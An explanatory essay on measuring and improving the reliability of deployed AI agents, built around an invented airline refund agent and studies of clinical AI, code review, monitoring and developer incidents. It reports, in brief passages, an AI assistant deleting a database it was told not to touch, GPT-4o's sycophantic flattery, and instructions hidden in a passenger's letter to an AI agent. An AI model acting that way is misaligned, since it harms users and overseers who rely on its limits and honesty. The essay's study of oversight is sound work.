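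Fewer errors don't necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign that the model had harmed patients and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

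That trial had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. With about 4,650 patients in each group, it could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but would be less reliable if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off. Deaths matter more than measures close to a system's use, such as diagnostic errors, but are harder to link to the system because many other things affect them.

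In all of these cases a trained person made the final decision, but this safeguard has limits. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The more successful projects also adapted the system or the way staff worked with it. Hospitals retrained the sepsis program on their own patients, and Penda worked on getting its clinicians to use the assistant. The refund agent has neither advantage if the airline installs it as delivered and lets it decide alone.

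### Testing carry-over directly

In silent running, a system receives real cases and records what it would do, while the existing process makes the decisions. The four health systems did this with the first sepsis program, which kept scoring patients in the background after the second took over the alerts. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both programs silently, but the hospitals needed working alerts for patient care.

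Suppose the airline runs its refund agent silently for a month. Clerks decide all 10,000 requests as usual, and the agent then decides each one from the same file. The two disagree on 800 requests. A supervisor who doesn't know which decision is whose judges a random 200 of these and finds the agent wrong on 125 and the clerk wrong on 75. She also judges a random 300 of the other 9,200 requests and finds both wrong on 6. Scaled up to the whole month, her findings are:

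| | Requests | Agent wrong | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and clerk disagree | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Agent and clerk agree | 9,200 | 184 | 184 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 684 (6.8%) | 484 (4.8%) |

The agent's accuracy at this airline is about 93%, not 95%, and the clerks are about 2 points more accurate. The estimate of that gap has a margin of error of about 1 point. It requires checking only the 200 disputed files, because a mistake made by both the agent and the clerks lowers their accuracy equally. At ten minutes a file, the check takes about 33 hours.

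Silent running tests the agent on the airline's own cases and database, and the genuine messages give the model few signs that it is being tested. But it doesn't test the agent's conversations with passengers, because the agent works from files that clerks have already completed by asking the follow-up questions. The airline doesn't learn whether the agent would have asked for a missing death certificate, or whether the passenger would have given up. Thieves also have no chance to probe the agent for weaknesses, because it isn't paying anyone.

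Staged release, such as the rising refund cap described earlier, exposes the agent to passengers but doesn't allow a fair comparison. If complaints rise in the month when the agent takes on more requests, a storm might be the cause. A randomized rollout deals with this by randomly choosing which cases the agent handles, so a storm affects both those cases and the rest.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has run such experiments in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one from August 2024 with 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the others handled every chat themselves. The experiment therefore tested a supervised agent, which differs from the refund agent's job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test of an AI assistant among 5,940 customer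 service workers. All had less than a year in the job, so the results may not apply to experienced staff. Alibaba gave each system to all workers the day after its experiment ended, which left no comparison group for studying longer-term effects.

The airline could assign bookings at random to the agent or the clerks, so that a passenger who writes twice stays with the same decision-maker. Suppose the agent and the clerks each receive 5,000 requests in a month, and 6% of the agent's passengers abandon their claims, compared with 3% of the clerks'. That 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and the airline can calculate it from its logs without reviewing any files. Comparing accuracy takes more work because someone has to review the decisions. If the supervisor reviewed 1,000 from each group, the margin would be about 2 points, as large as the difference seen in silent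 running. Chance differences between the two groups' requests add to the uncertainty.

Even then, a month would be too short to measure rare failures, such as a refund paid to a thief. Clerks with half their usual workload might decide more carefully, which would make the agent look worse by comparison. Thieves might also take many months to discover the agent's weaknesses.

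## Making a system more reliable than its model

The refund agent may be less accurate at the airline than in the supplier's tests. The airline cannot retrain the model, but it can change the system around it. It can limit what the agent decides, check decisions before they take effect, run the agent several times on the same request, or pass some requests to clerks. How much each change helps depends on how errors arise and spread, especially in long tasks.

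### Errors in long tasks

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any unrepaired error makes the task fail, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.95% of steps right, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

That calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its own mistakes. If the refund agent mistypes a booking reference, the database returns no match and the agent tries again. An agent that repairs 80% of its errors this way ends up with 99.8% of steps correct and finishes 96% of its tasks. But a misread rule about downgrades produces no error message to prompt a correction.

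The calculation also misleads when errors cluster in a few tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and an agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the tenth is hard and it gets 90.9% right. The agent still gets 99% of all steps right, but it finishes 90% of tasks instead of 82%, because most of the errors occur in the hard tasks.

A mistake is harder to repair once the agent builds on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term contamination for cases where the agent keeps a wrong fact and reuses it. If the refund agent records the wrong fare class at the third step, it will apply the wrong rule and calculate the wrong amount. Rechecking the arithmetic at the end won't help, because the arithmetic is correct for the wrong fare. The airline therefore has to measure success on whole requests, since accuracy per step doesn't show how many errors the agent repairs.

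### Narrowing the job and the permitted actions

In the invented figures for the airline, requests for exceptions and requests about bereavement or illness make up a fifth of the total but account for 305 of the 500 monthly errors. If clerks take over those 2,000 requests, the agent keeps 8,000 with 195 errors, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2.4%. The clerks need about 333 hours a month to handle the extra requests.

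This works only if the airline can tell the types of request apart. A passenger may ask to cancel a booking and mention a death in the family five messages later. If the agent keeps 50 bereavement requests by mistake, it will get about 14 of them wrong at its usual error rate of 28%.

Limits on actions, by contrast, stop the agent from doing certain things at all. An instruction is a weak limit. Replit's assistant, for example, deleted a database it had been told not to touch. Hsu and colleagues sort bank agents into five tiers of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only makes suggestions. In the middle tier, it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. One tier higher, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. At the top, nobody approves its actions, and software blocks everything outside its limits. Under this scheme, a bank's claim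 about what its agent can do is false if the agent's access rights permit a prohibited action, even if the agent has never taken it.

The refund agent belongs in the top tier. Its software can block payments to strangers' accounts but not wrong refunds to the right account, because those use the same action as correct refunds.

### Automatic checks

A program can check a decision against a record or rule before the decision takes effect. Suppose that 60 of the agent's 100 wrong partial refunds are miscalculated and the other 40 go to passengers who weren't entitled to anything. A program that recalculates every amount will catch all 60 but none of the 40, however accurate it is, because it doesn't check whether passengers are entitled to a refund.

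*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this limit with a simulation of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, in which AI flagged suspicious cases and people corrected them. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, 27 reached it, because this review can find types of error that the AI misses.

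Having many checks doesn't guarantee reliability either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of one agent system in production, reports that 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks passed during most of the system's silent failures. The most productive way to find these failures was to have a person use the product for half an hour a week. The team also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented fact, but it had bugs of its own and once wrongly flagged text as cut off.

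### Repeated attempts and voting

The airline can run the agent three times on each request and take the majority decision, as long as no run pays anyone before the vote. If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The three runs share a model, a scaffold and a policy document, so all three may fail on some of the same requests. Suppose this happens on 6% of requests. A run that is right 90% of the time overall must then be right on 95.7% of the others. If the runs fail independently on those, the majority gets 99.5% of them right, which is 0.94 × 99.5% = 93.5% of all requests. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.5%, compared with 2.8% if all failures were independent. Five runs would be right on 93.9% of requests, and no number of runs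 can exceed 94%.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each run has a 40% chance of deciding a certain kind of request correctly, the majority of three independent runs is right only 35% of the time. An agent that gives the same answer in every run gains nothing from voting, so the consistency score described earlier gives a rough idea of how much voting could help.

Using different models should reduce shared failures. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which also add up when several systems' findings are pooled.

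*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar problem with omissions when language models check AI-written clinical notes. The researchers tried five remedies, including giving the judge more votes and changing its instructions, but none let it reliably tell a complete note from an incomplete one. Similarly, if the airline's agent failed to ask for a missing document in one run, it would probably fail to ask in all three.

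### Deferral

Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Suppose the refund agent reports its confidence in each decision, and the airline sends the cases with the lowest confidence to clerks, who decide them afresh from the file. The table shows invented results for 10,000 requests.

| Share the agent handles | Agent's errors | Agent's error rate | Clerks' errors | All errors |
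|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 250 | 2.8% | 100 | 350 |
| 80% | 150 | 1.9% | 160 | 310 |
| 70% | 90 | 1.3% | 210 | 300 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.8% | 270 | 310 |

The agent's error rate keeps falling as it handles fewer requests, and a supplier could advertise the 0.8% rate. But the total number of errors hardly changes after the first 20% of requests are deferred to clerks, because clerks make mistakes too. Reducing the agent's share of requests from 80% to 70% takes the clerks another 167 hours a month and prevents ten errors. Deferring half of all requests is worse than deferring 30%.

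The shape of this curve depends on the agent's discrimination. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured the effect on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems, calculated the reliability of the whole system as

R = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases the AI handles alone, *a* its accuracy on those cases, and *h* the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. They chose a confidence threshold for each of 16 systems on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower confidence limit of its result reached the target.

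GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. By the formula, sending cases to reviewers at random would have meant reviewing just under half for either model, including the researchers' five-point safety margin. GPT-5.4's confidence therefore saved much less work than Sonnet 5's. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to discrimination. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, which left few thresholds to choose from.

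The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly, so no threshold could lift a system above 90%. Even the 76% target would be far too low for the airline.

### Human review

In human review, a person checks a decision the agent has already made. If the agent is wrong on 5% of requests and clerks catch 60% of the errors, 2% of requests still end in a wrong decision. Clerks also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, they add 95 errors per 10,000 requests to the 200 they missed, and the final error rate is about 3%.

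The false alarms matter more as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent makes 50 errors, and clerks catch 30 of them but wrongly reverse about 100 correct decisions. The airline ends up with about 120 errors instead of 50. With these figures, review adds more errors than it removes once the agent's error rate is below 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.60), or about 1.6%. A second clerk who confirms each reversal would remove most of the false alarms.

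The 60% may also be too high. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the code in which they missed a defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

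Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%.

Experts miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Sometimes the AI's answer misleads the reviewer. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help and missed 35 diagnoses, 19 of them on slides that the AI had also got wrong. Those 19 came from only six cases, and in four of these, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without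 the AI. The AI's confidence was low in all six, so deferral might have kept its wrong answers from the pathologists.

Errors were common in all of these experiments, whereas a clerk who checks a good refund agent may see one in 200 files. People who search images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this happens to trained radiologists and airport security officers and is hard to prevent. Searching an image is a different task from checking a refund, so the size of the effect may differ for refunds. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a test set with extra cancers may make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening.

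Reviewers' expectations about the error rate also change how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewers were language models. When they were told that 3% of drafts contained errors but the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react differently, but a clerk who has heard that the agent is 95% accurate has the same reason to skip checking the booking record.

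The airline can measure its clerks' catch rate by slipping known errors into their queue. The result will probably be too high, because planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones.

### Review as a bottleneck

If checking a file takes as long as deciding it, reviewing all 10,000 requests takes 1,667 hours a month, and the agent saves no labour. Software companies met this problem first. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally read before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in ten months, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

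| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. But neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that neither measure captures hidden defects or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so results at other firms may differ.

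Other studies suggest this company is not unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI's review comments are valid, while 13% to 23% let AI write such comments on its own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. By that standard, many of the silent approvals at the company He's team studied may not count as oversight.

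### Reversible actions and spending limits

Some measures reduce the cost of the agent's errors without reducing how often it makes them. Suppose 200 of the agent's 500 monthly errors are overpayments averaging $250, for a loss of $50,000. If the airline holds every refund for three days and its fraud team stops 40 of the overpayments in that time, the loss drops to $40,000. The agent still makes 500 errors a month, and honest passengers wait three days longer for their refunds.

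A spending limit protects against rarer and larger losses. If thieves discover a phrase that gets any claim approved, a limit of $75,000 a day caps their daily take, however many claims they send. But the limit also blocks legitimate refunds once the thieves have used it up. In the Princeton safety score, these measures lower only the severity of violations.

Reversing an action may not undo its consequences. The airline can reverse a wrong refusal in a minute, but only if the passenger appeals, and by then she may have missed a funeral because she couldn't afford another ticket.

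### What deployed teams do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 agents in production or pilot use. Reliability was the top development challenge, and the teams dealt with it mostly by restricting the agent:

- 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.
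- 16 of the 20 interviewed teams gave the agent a fixed workflow instead of letting it plan freely. The one team that allowed free exploration did so only in an isolated test environment.
- 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used rules.

Some agents could only read data. One wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams sent experts low-confidence answers and a random sample of high-confidence ones.

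These percentages are rough. All questions were optional, and only 31 respondents answered the one about checking, so the 74% represents about 23 teams. Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and developers have released several generations of models since.

### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

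*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) uses the findings of Pan's team to argue that teams limit autonomy because current models aren't reliable enough for long independent work. If so, teams should relax the limits as models improve. Some evidence supports this. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break far fewer rules and estimate their overall success rate more accurately. The company in He's study reduced the share of changes that people reviewed, and its rate of reversals did not rise.

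The opposing view is that people use better models for harder and less supervised work, which requires more reliability. If an agent's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5% while its tasks grow from 20 steps to 40, its success rate stays at about 82% (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.995⁴⁰). If its error rate per task halves while the number of tasks triples, it makes 50% more errors. Rabanser's team recommends that reliability requirements increase with autonomy. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. One team they interviewed kept running older models because newer ones broke its workflow.

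Human review also gets weaker as errors become rare. Suppose a new model cuts the refund agent's error rate from 5% to 1%, and the clerks' catch rate drops from 60% to 30% because they rarely see an error. Ignoring false alarms, the error rate after review falls from 2% to 0.7%. That is less than a threefold reduction, although the model's own error rate fell fivefold.

The two views disagree mainly about what organisations will do with better models. The refund agent's job is fixed, so the airline could reasonably stop reviewing routine cancellations once random audits confirm that a better model has a lower error rate. For general agents, the second view has more support, because deferral depends on discrimination, which has not improved steadily. Blocked actions and spending limits are worth keeping in both cases, since they cost little and protect against failures too rare for the airline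 to have measured.

### Three methods on the refund agent

The airline could combine a narrower job, an automatic check and deferral. Clerks decide the 2,000 requests about exceptions, bereavement and illness, and get 120 wrong. That leaves the agent with 8,000 requests and 195 errors.

A program then compares the agent's decisions with the flight records and recalculates the amounts. It catches 90 of the 195 errors and flags 60 correct decisions by mistake. Clerks decide these 150 requests and get 8 wrong. Finally, the agent defers the 500 least confident of its other 7,850 decisions to clerks. These include 40 of the 105 remaining errors, and the clerks get 25 of the 500 wrong.

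| Who decides | Requests | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 7,350 | 65 |
| Clerks, exceptions, bereavement and illness | 2,000 | 120 |
| Clerks, decisions that failed the check | 150 | 8 |
| Clerks, low-confidence decisions | 500 | 25 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 218 (2.2%) |

The error rate falls from 5% to 2.2% with the same model. The clerks handle 2,650 requests, which takes about 440 hours a month instead of the 1,667 they would need to decide every request. The combination also makes fewer errors than clerks working alone, who got 4.8% of requests wrong in the silent run described earlier.

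The methods overlap, so their separate benefits don't add up. Used alone, deferral removed 150 errors with the first 1,000 files. Combined with the other methods, it prevents only 15 errors for 500 files, because clerks already have most of the difficult requests. The automatic check prevents 82 errors for 150 files. If the airline is short of clerks, it should drop deferral first.

Clerks now make 153 of the 218 remaining errors, so a second opinion on bereavement requests would help more than a better model. All of these figures are forecasts until the airline audits a random sample of final decisions, including clerks' decisions.

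## Who can check a reliability claim after release

With clerks handling the hardest requests, the airline expects 2.2% of its final decisions to be wrong. That forecast applies to the model, scaffold and refund policy in use when it was made, and any of these can change after release. Several parties could check whether the forecast still holds, but each has only part of the information it would need.

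### What each party sees of the refund agent

The scaffold sends text to the model developer's servers, including passengers' messages and booking details. The developer also knows when it changes its own software, but not whether a passenger appealed or what a clerk decided. Its staff can't freely read the text it holds, either. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explains that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations with Claude.

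The supplier that built the scaffold knows when it rewrites the agent's instructions or replaces a tool, but it sees the agent's logs only if the airline shares them.

The airline has the most information, including the requests, decisions, payments and appeals, and it can pay clerks to check a random sample. But it can't see inside the model or tell whether the developer has changed how it runs. It also may not know how its own staff work. Rao and colleagues report that employees sometimes use AI services on personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. If a clerk asks a chatbot on a personal account to judge a refund, the airline will record the answer as an independent human label.

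A passenger sees one decision and the reason the agent gave for it. She may know facts that nobody else involved knows, such as the date of her mother's death. She can't see whether the airline paid other people with the same claim, so she can't tell a rare mistake from a common one.

An auditor can check only what the airline agrees to show her. If she had the full logs and could choose the sample herself, she could repeat the airline's random audit and calculate her own error rate. From the policy documents alone, she could confirm that a rule about identity checks exists, but not that the agent follows it. Access can determine whether an audit succeeds. Rao's team cites an exercise in which several groups tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the group without access to the training data failed.

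A regulator can collect complaints about many airlines and may have the power to demand documents. But it usually gets involved after the harm has happened, and Rao's team cites a finding that many American agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. Comparing companies is also hard because they describe their agents in different terms, a problem Hsu and colleagues raise about banks.

### What practitioners told NIST

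Rao's team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, along with passages from the 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | A question it would ask about the refund agent |
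|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still decide as many requests correctly as at release? |
| Operational | Does it respond promptly, every day, on every server? |
| Human factors | Do passengers understand its explanations? |
| Security | Can thieves trick it into paying them? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the laws on consumers and personal data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of passengers suffer more of its errors? |

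The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, so its list can include an obstacle that one person raised alongside one that troubles everybody. The smaller meetings were by invitation, and the quotations come from the hosts' notes because nobody recorded the workshops. The list is still useful because most of its entries apply directly to the refund agent.

Late or missing labels make reliability hard to check after release. Organisations also lack agreed baselines (the normal level of performance) and thresholds (how far performance may fall before someone acts). Suppose the airline tests its agent every night and investigates any score so low that an unchanged agent would get it only one night in 20. It will investigate about 18 false alarms a year. If it instead waits for a score that would occur by chance only one night in 1,000, it will have a false alarm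 about every three years but miss many real declines, and there is no standard for choosing between these errors.

Different companies hold the logs needed to trace an error. To find out why a passenger received $250 too much, someone may need the developer's record of what the model wrote, the supplier's record of the database query and the bank's record of the payment. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and deploying companies each hold only part of the information. They also cite a 2024 index of developers' openness, which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deploying company tells them.

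Privacy law can stop these parties from combining their data. Refund files contain death certificates and medical letters, and a company often needs consent to share them. Developers may also have promised business customers to keep activity logs confidential. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because the time of a request and the details of a journey can still identify a passenger.

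Developers treat details of their models as trade secrets, and they risk lawsuits if they publish what data they trained on. Participants also complained that companies have little reason to report incidents. For example, an airline that discloses 500 wrong decisions looks worse than a competitor that didn't count its own.

Monitoring costs money too, especially when people have to do it. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts will have blind spots and be overconfident. Some participants said customers won't pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

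Many of these obstacles are weaker for the airline than for a maker of general chatbots. The airline owns the refund files, employs people who can judge them and has a written policy to judge them against. Its random audits take tens of hours a month, which it can manage if it wants to check. It has a harder time learning about changes that other companies make to its agent.

### How a claim expires

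The written reliability claim for the refund agent covers the current model, scaffold and refund policy. The airline controls only the policy. The developer can retrain the model and keep its name, or change the software that runs it. The supplier can edit the agent's instructions or connect it to a cheaper source of flight data. If the new source lists diverted flights as completed, the agent will start refusing valid refund requests, even though the model hasn't changed.

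After a material change, the airline has to restart its count of failure-free trials, but it will only do so if somebody notices the change. In three documented cases, a developer released a change that made its product worse, and its tests did not detect the problem.

| | Claude models, 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Software that routes requests and runs the models | Training of the model | Scaffold around the models |
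| First harmful change | 5 August | 24 April | 4 March |
| Developer took up the problem | Late August | 27 April | Early March |
| Last repair | 18 September | 29 April | 20 April |
| Time from first change to last repair | 44 days | 5 days | 47 days |

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected a few users repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

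Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes left out the most probable one. A temporary repair from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, but engineers removed the repair because they believed they had fixed the cause. After that, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

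In early August, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints until late in the month. Its tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Small faults in the refund agent can be hard to detect. Suppose 0.8% of refund requests go to the wrong servers, where the agent gets 75% right instead of 95%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even if the airline knew the agent's normal accuracy exactly, clerks would have to check about 147,000 requests, more than it receives in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and checking about 420 requests would give the same chance of detection.

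In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

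The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it. By Sunday, three days after the release began, early use and user feedback had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and, starting Monday, took about 24 hours to restore the old version.

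The experts' vague unease was better evidence than the ratings, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model by numbers alone. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A company that relied on the model would have had to discover the new behaviour itself.

The quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, declined in the spring of 2026. The underlying models had not changed, as Willison (2026) stressed in his commentary *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the start to 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Internal tests had suggested only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

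On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful until engineers fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, they added an instruction to write less, which lowered the quality of Claude's code and stayed in place until 20 April. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the decline looked broad and inconsistent, and at first neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced it.

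Anthropic's own checks missed the faults in Claude Code because employees were using different versions of the product from the public, the memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026). Session files were available outside the company, so Stella Laurenzo, who doesn't work there, could analyse 6,852 of them, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before acting to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults it found. None of these faults affected customers who used the same models through the company's API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026).

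These cases show that a skilled developer with many tests can still need its users to tell it that something is wrong. They can't show how often developers' tests fail, because companies rarely publish accounts of faults that their tests caught before release, and all three accounts come from the companies responsible.

### Why complaints aren't enough

Users also report declines that haven't happened. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng. They analysed more than 1.2 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes declaring both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month.

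People seem to have raised their standards as they met better systems. On a website where people compare AI answers, first-time voters judging unchanged models were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than first-time voters a year earlier. This increase held across languages and levels of difficulty. The share of "both bad" votes across the whole site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, because new models kept arriving. Complaints from paying customers may not follow the same pattern as these votes.

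If passengers' standards rise in this way, the refund agent's ratings could fall every month even though its decisions stay just as good. It is as easy to mistake a real fault for normal variation, as Anthropic at first did with the early reports it received in August 2025. To tell a real decline from a change in passengers' standards, the airline needs a measurement that doesn't depend on passengers' mood.

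### Remedies and their limits

Some developers let customers request a fixed version of a model, so that a retrained one doesn't replace it without notice. But developers eventually retire old versions, and a fixed model can still run on faulty software, as Sonnet 4 did in August 2025. The airline could instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. It would then control every update, but it would also have to find and repair faults itself. Participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that developers can't retract such models once people have copies.

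The airline could keep a private test set of 500 old requests, with answers that clerks have settled, and run the agent on it every week. Suppose the agent gets 475 right in a normal week and 455 the next, with 30 requests going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the agent hadn't changed, the 40 switches would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as bad as 30 to 10 would come up about once in 900 runs. The airline should therefore look for a change in the agent. The check takes none of the clerks' time.

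Test requests have to go through the same system as passengers' requests. Anthropic's staff missed bugs in 2026 because they were using a different version, and after the 2025 faults the company decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test set goes out of date whenever the refund policy changes, and it doesn't include thieves' newest tricks. It is no longer useful if the supplier or developer trains on it. A test of 500 requests would not reveal a drop of 0.16 percentage points, which amounts to less than one request.

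**Incident reporting.** An airline that finds an instruction to its AI agent hidden in a passenger's refund letter may dismiss it as an oddity, but if three airlines find the same thing in one month, there is a problem with the model they share. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends learning from American aviation, where anonymous, structured incident reports have greatly improved safety.

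AI lacks a comparable system. The existing databases each use their own criteria, participants at the NIST workshops didn't know where to report problems with a model, and incidents that reach the news get most of the attention. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports either, because the total number of uses is unknown. Thirty reports could come from a thousand refund requests or from a million.

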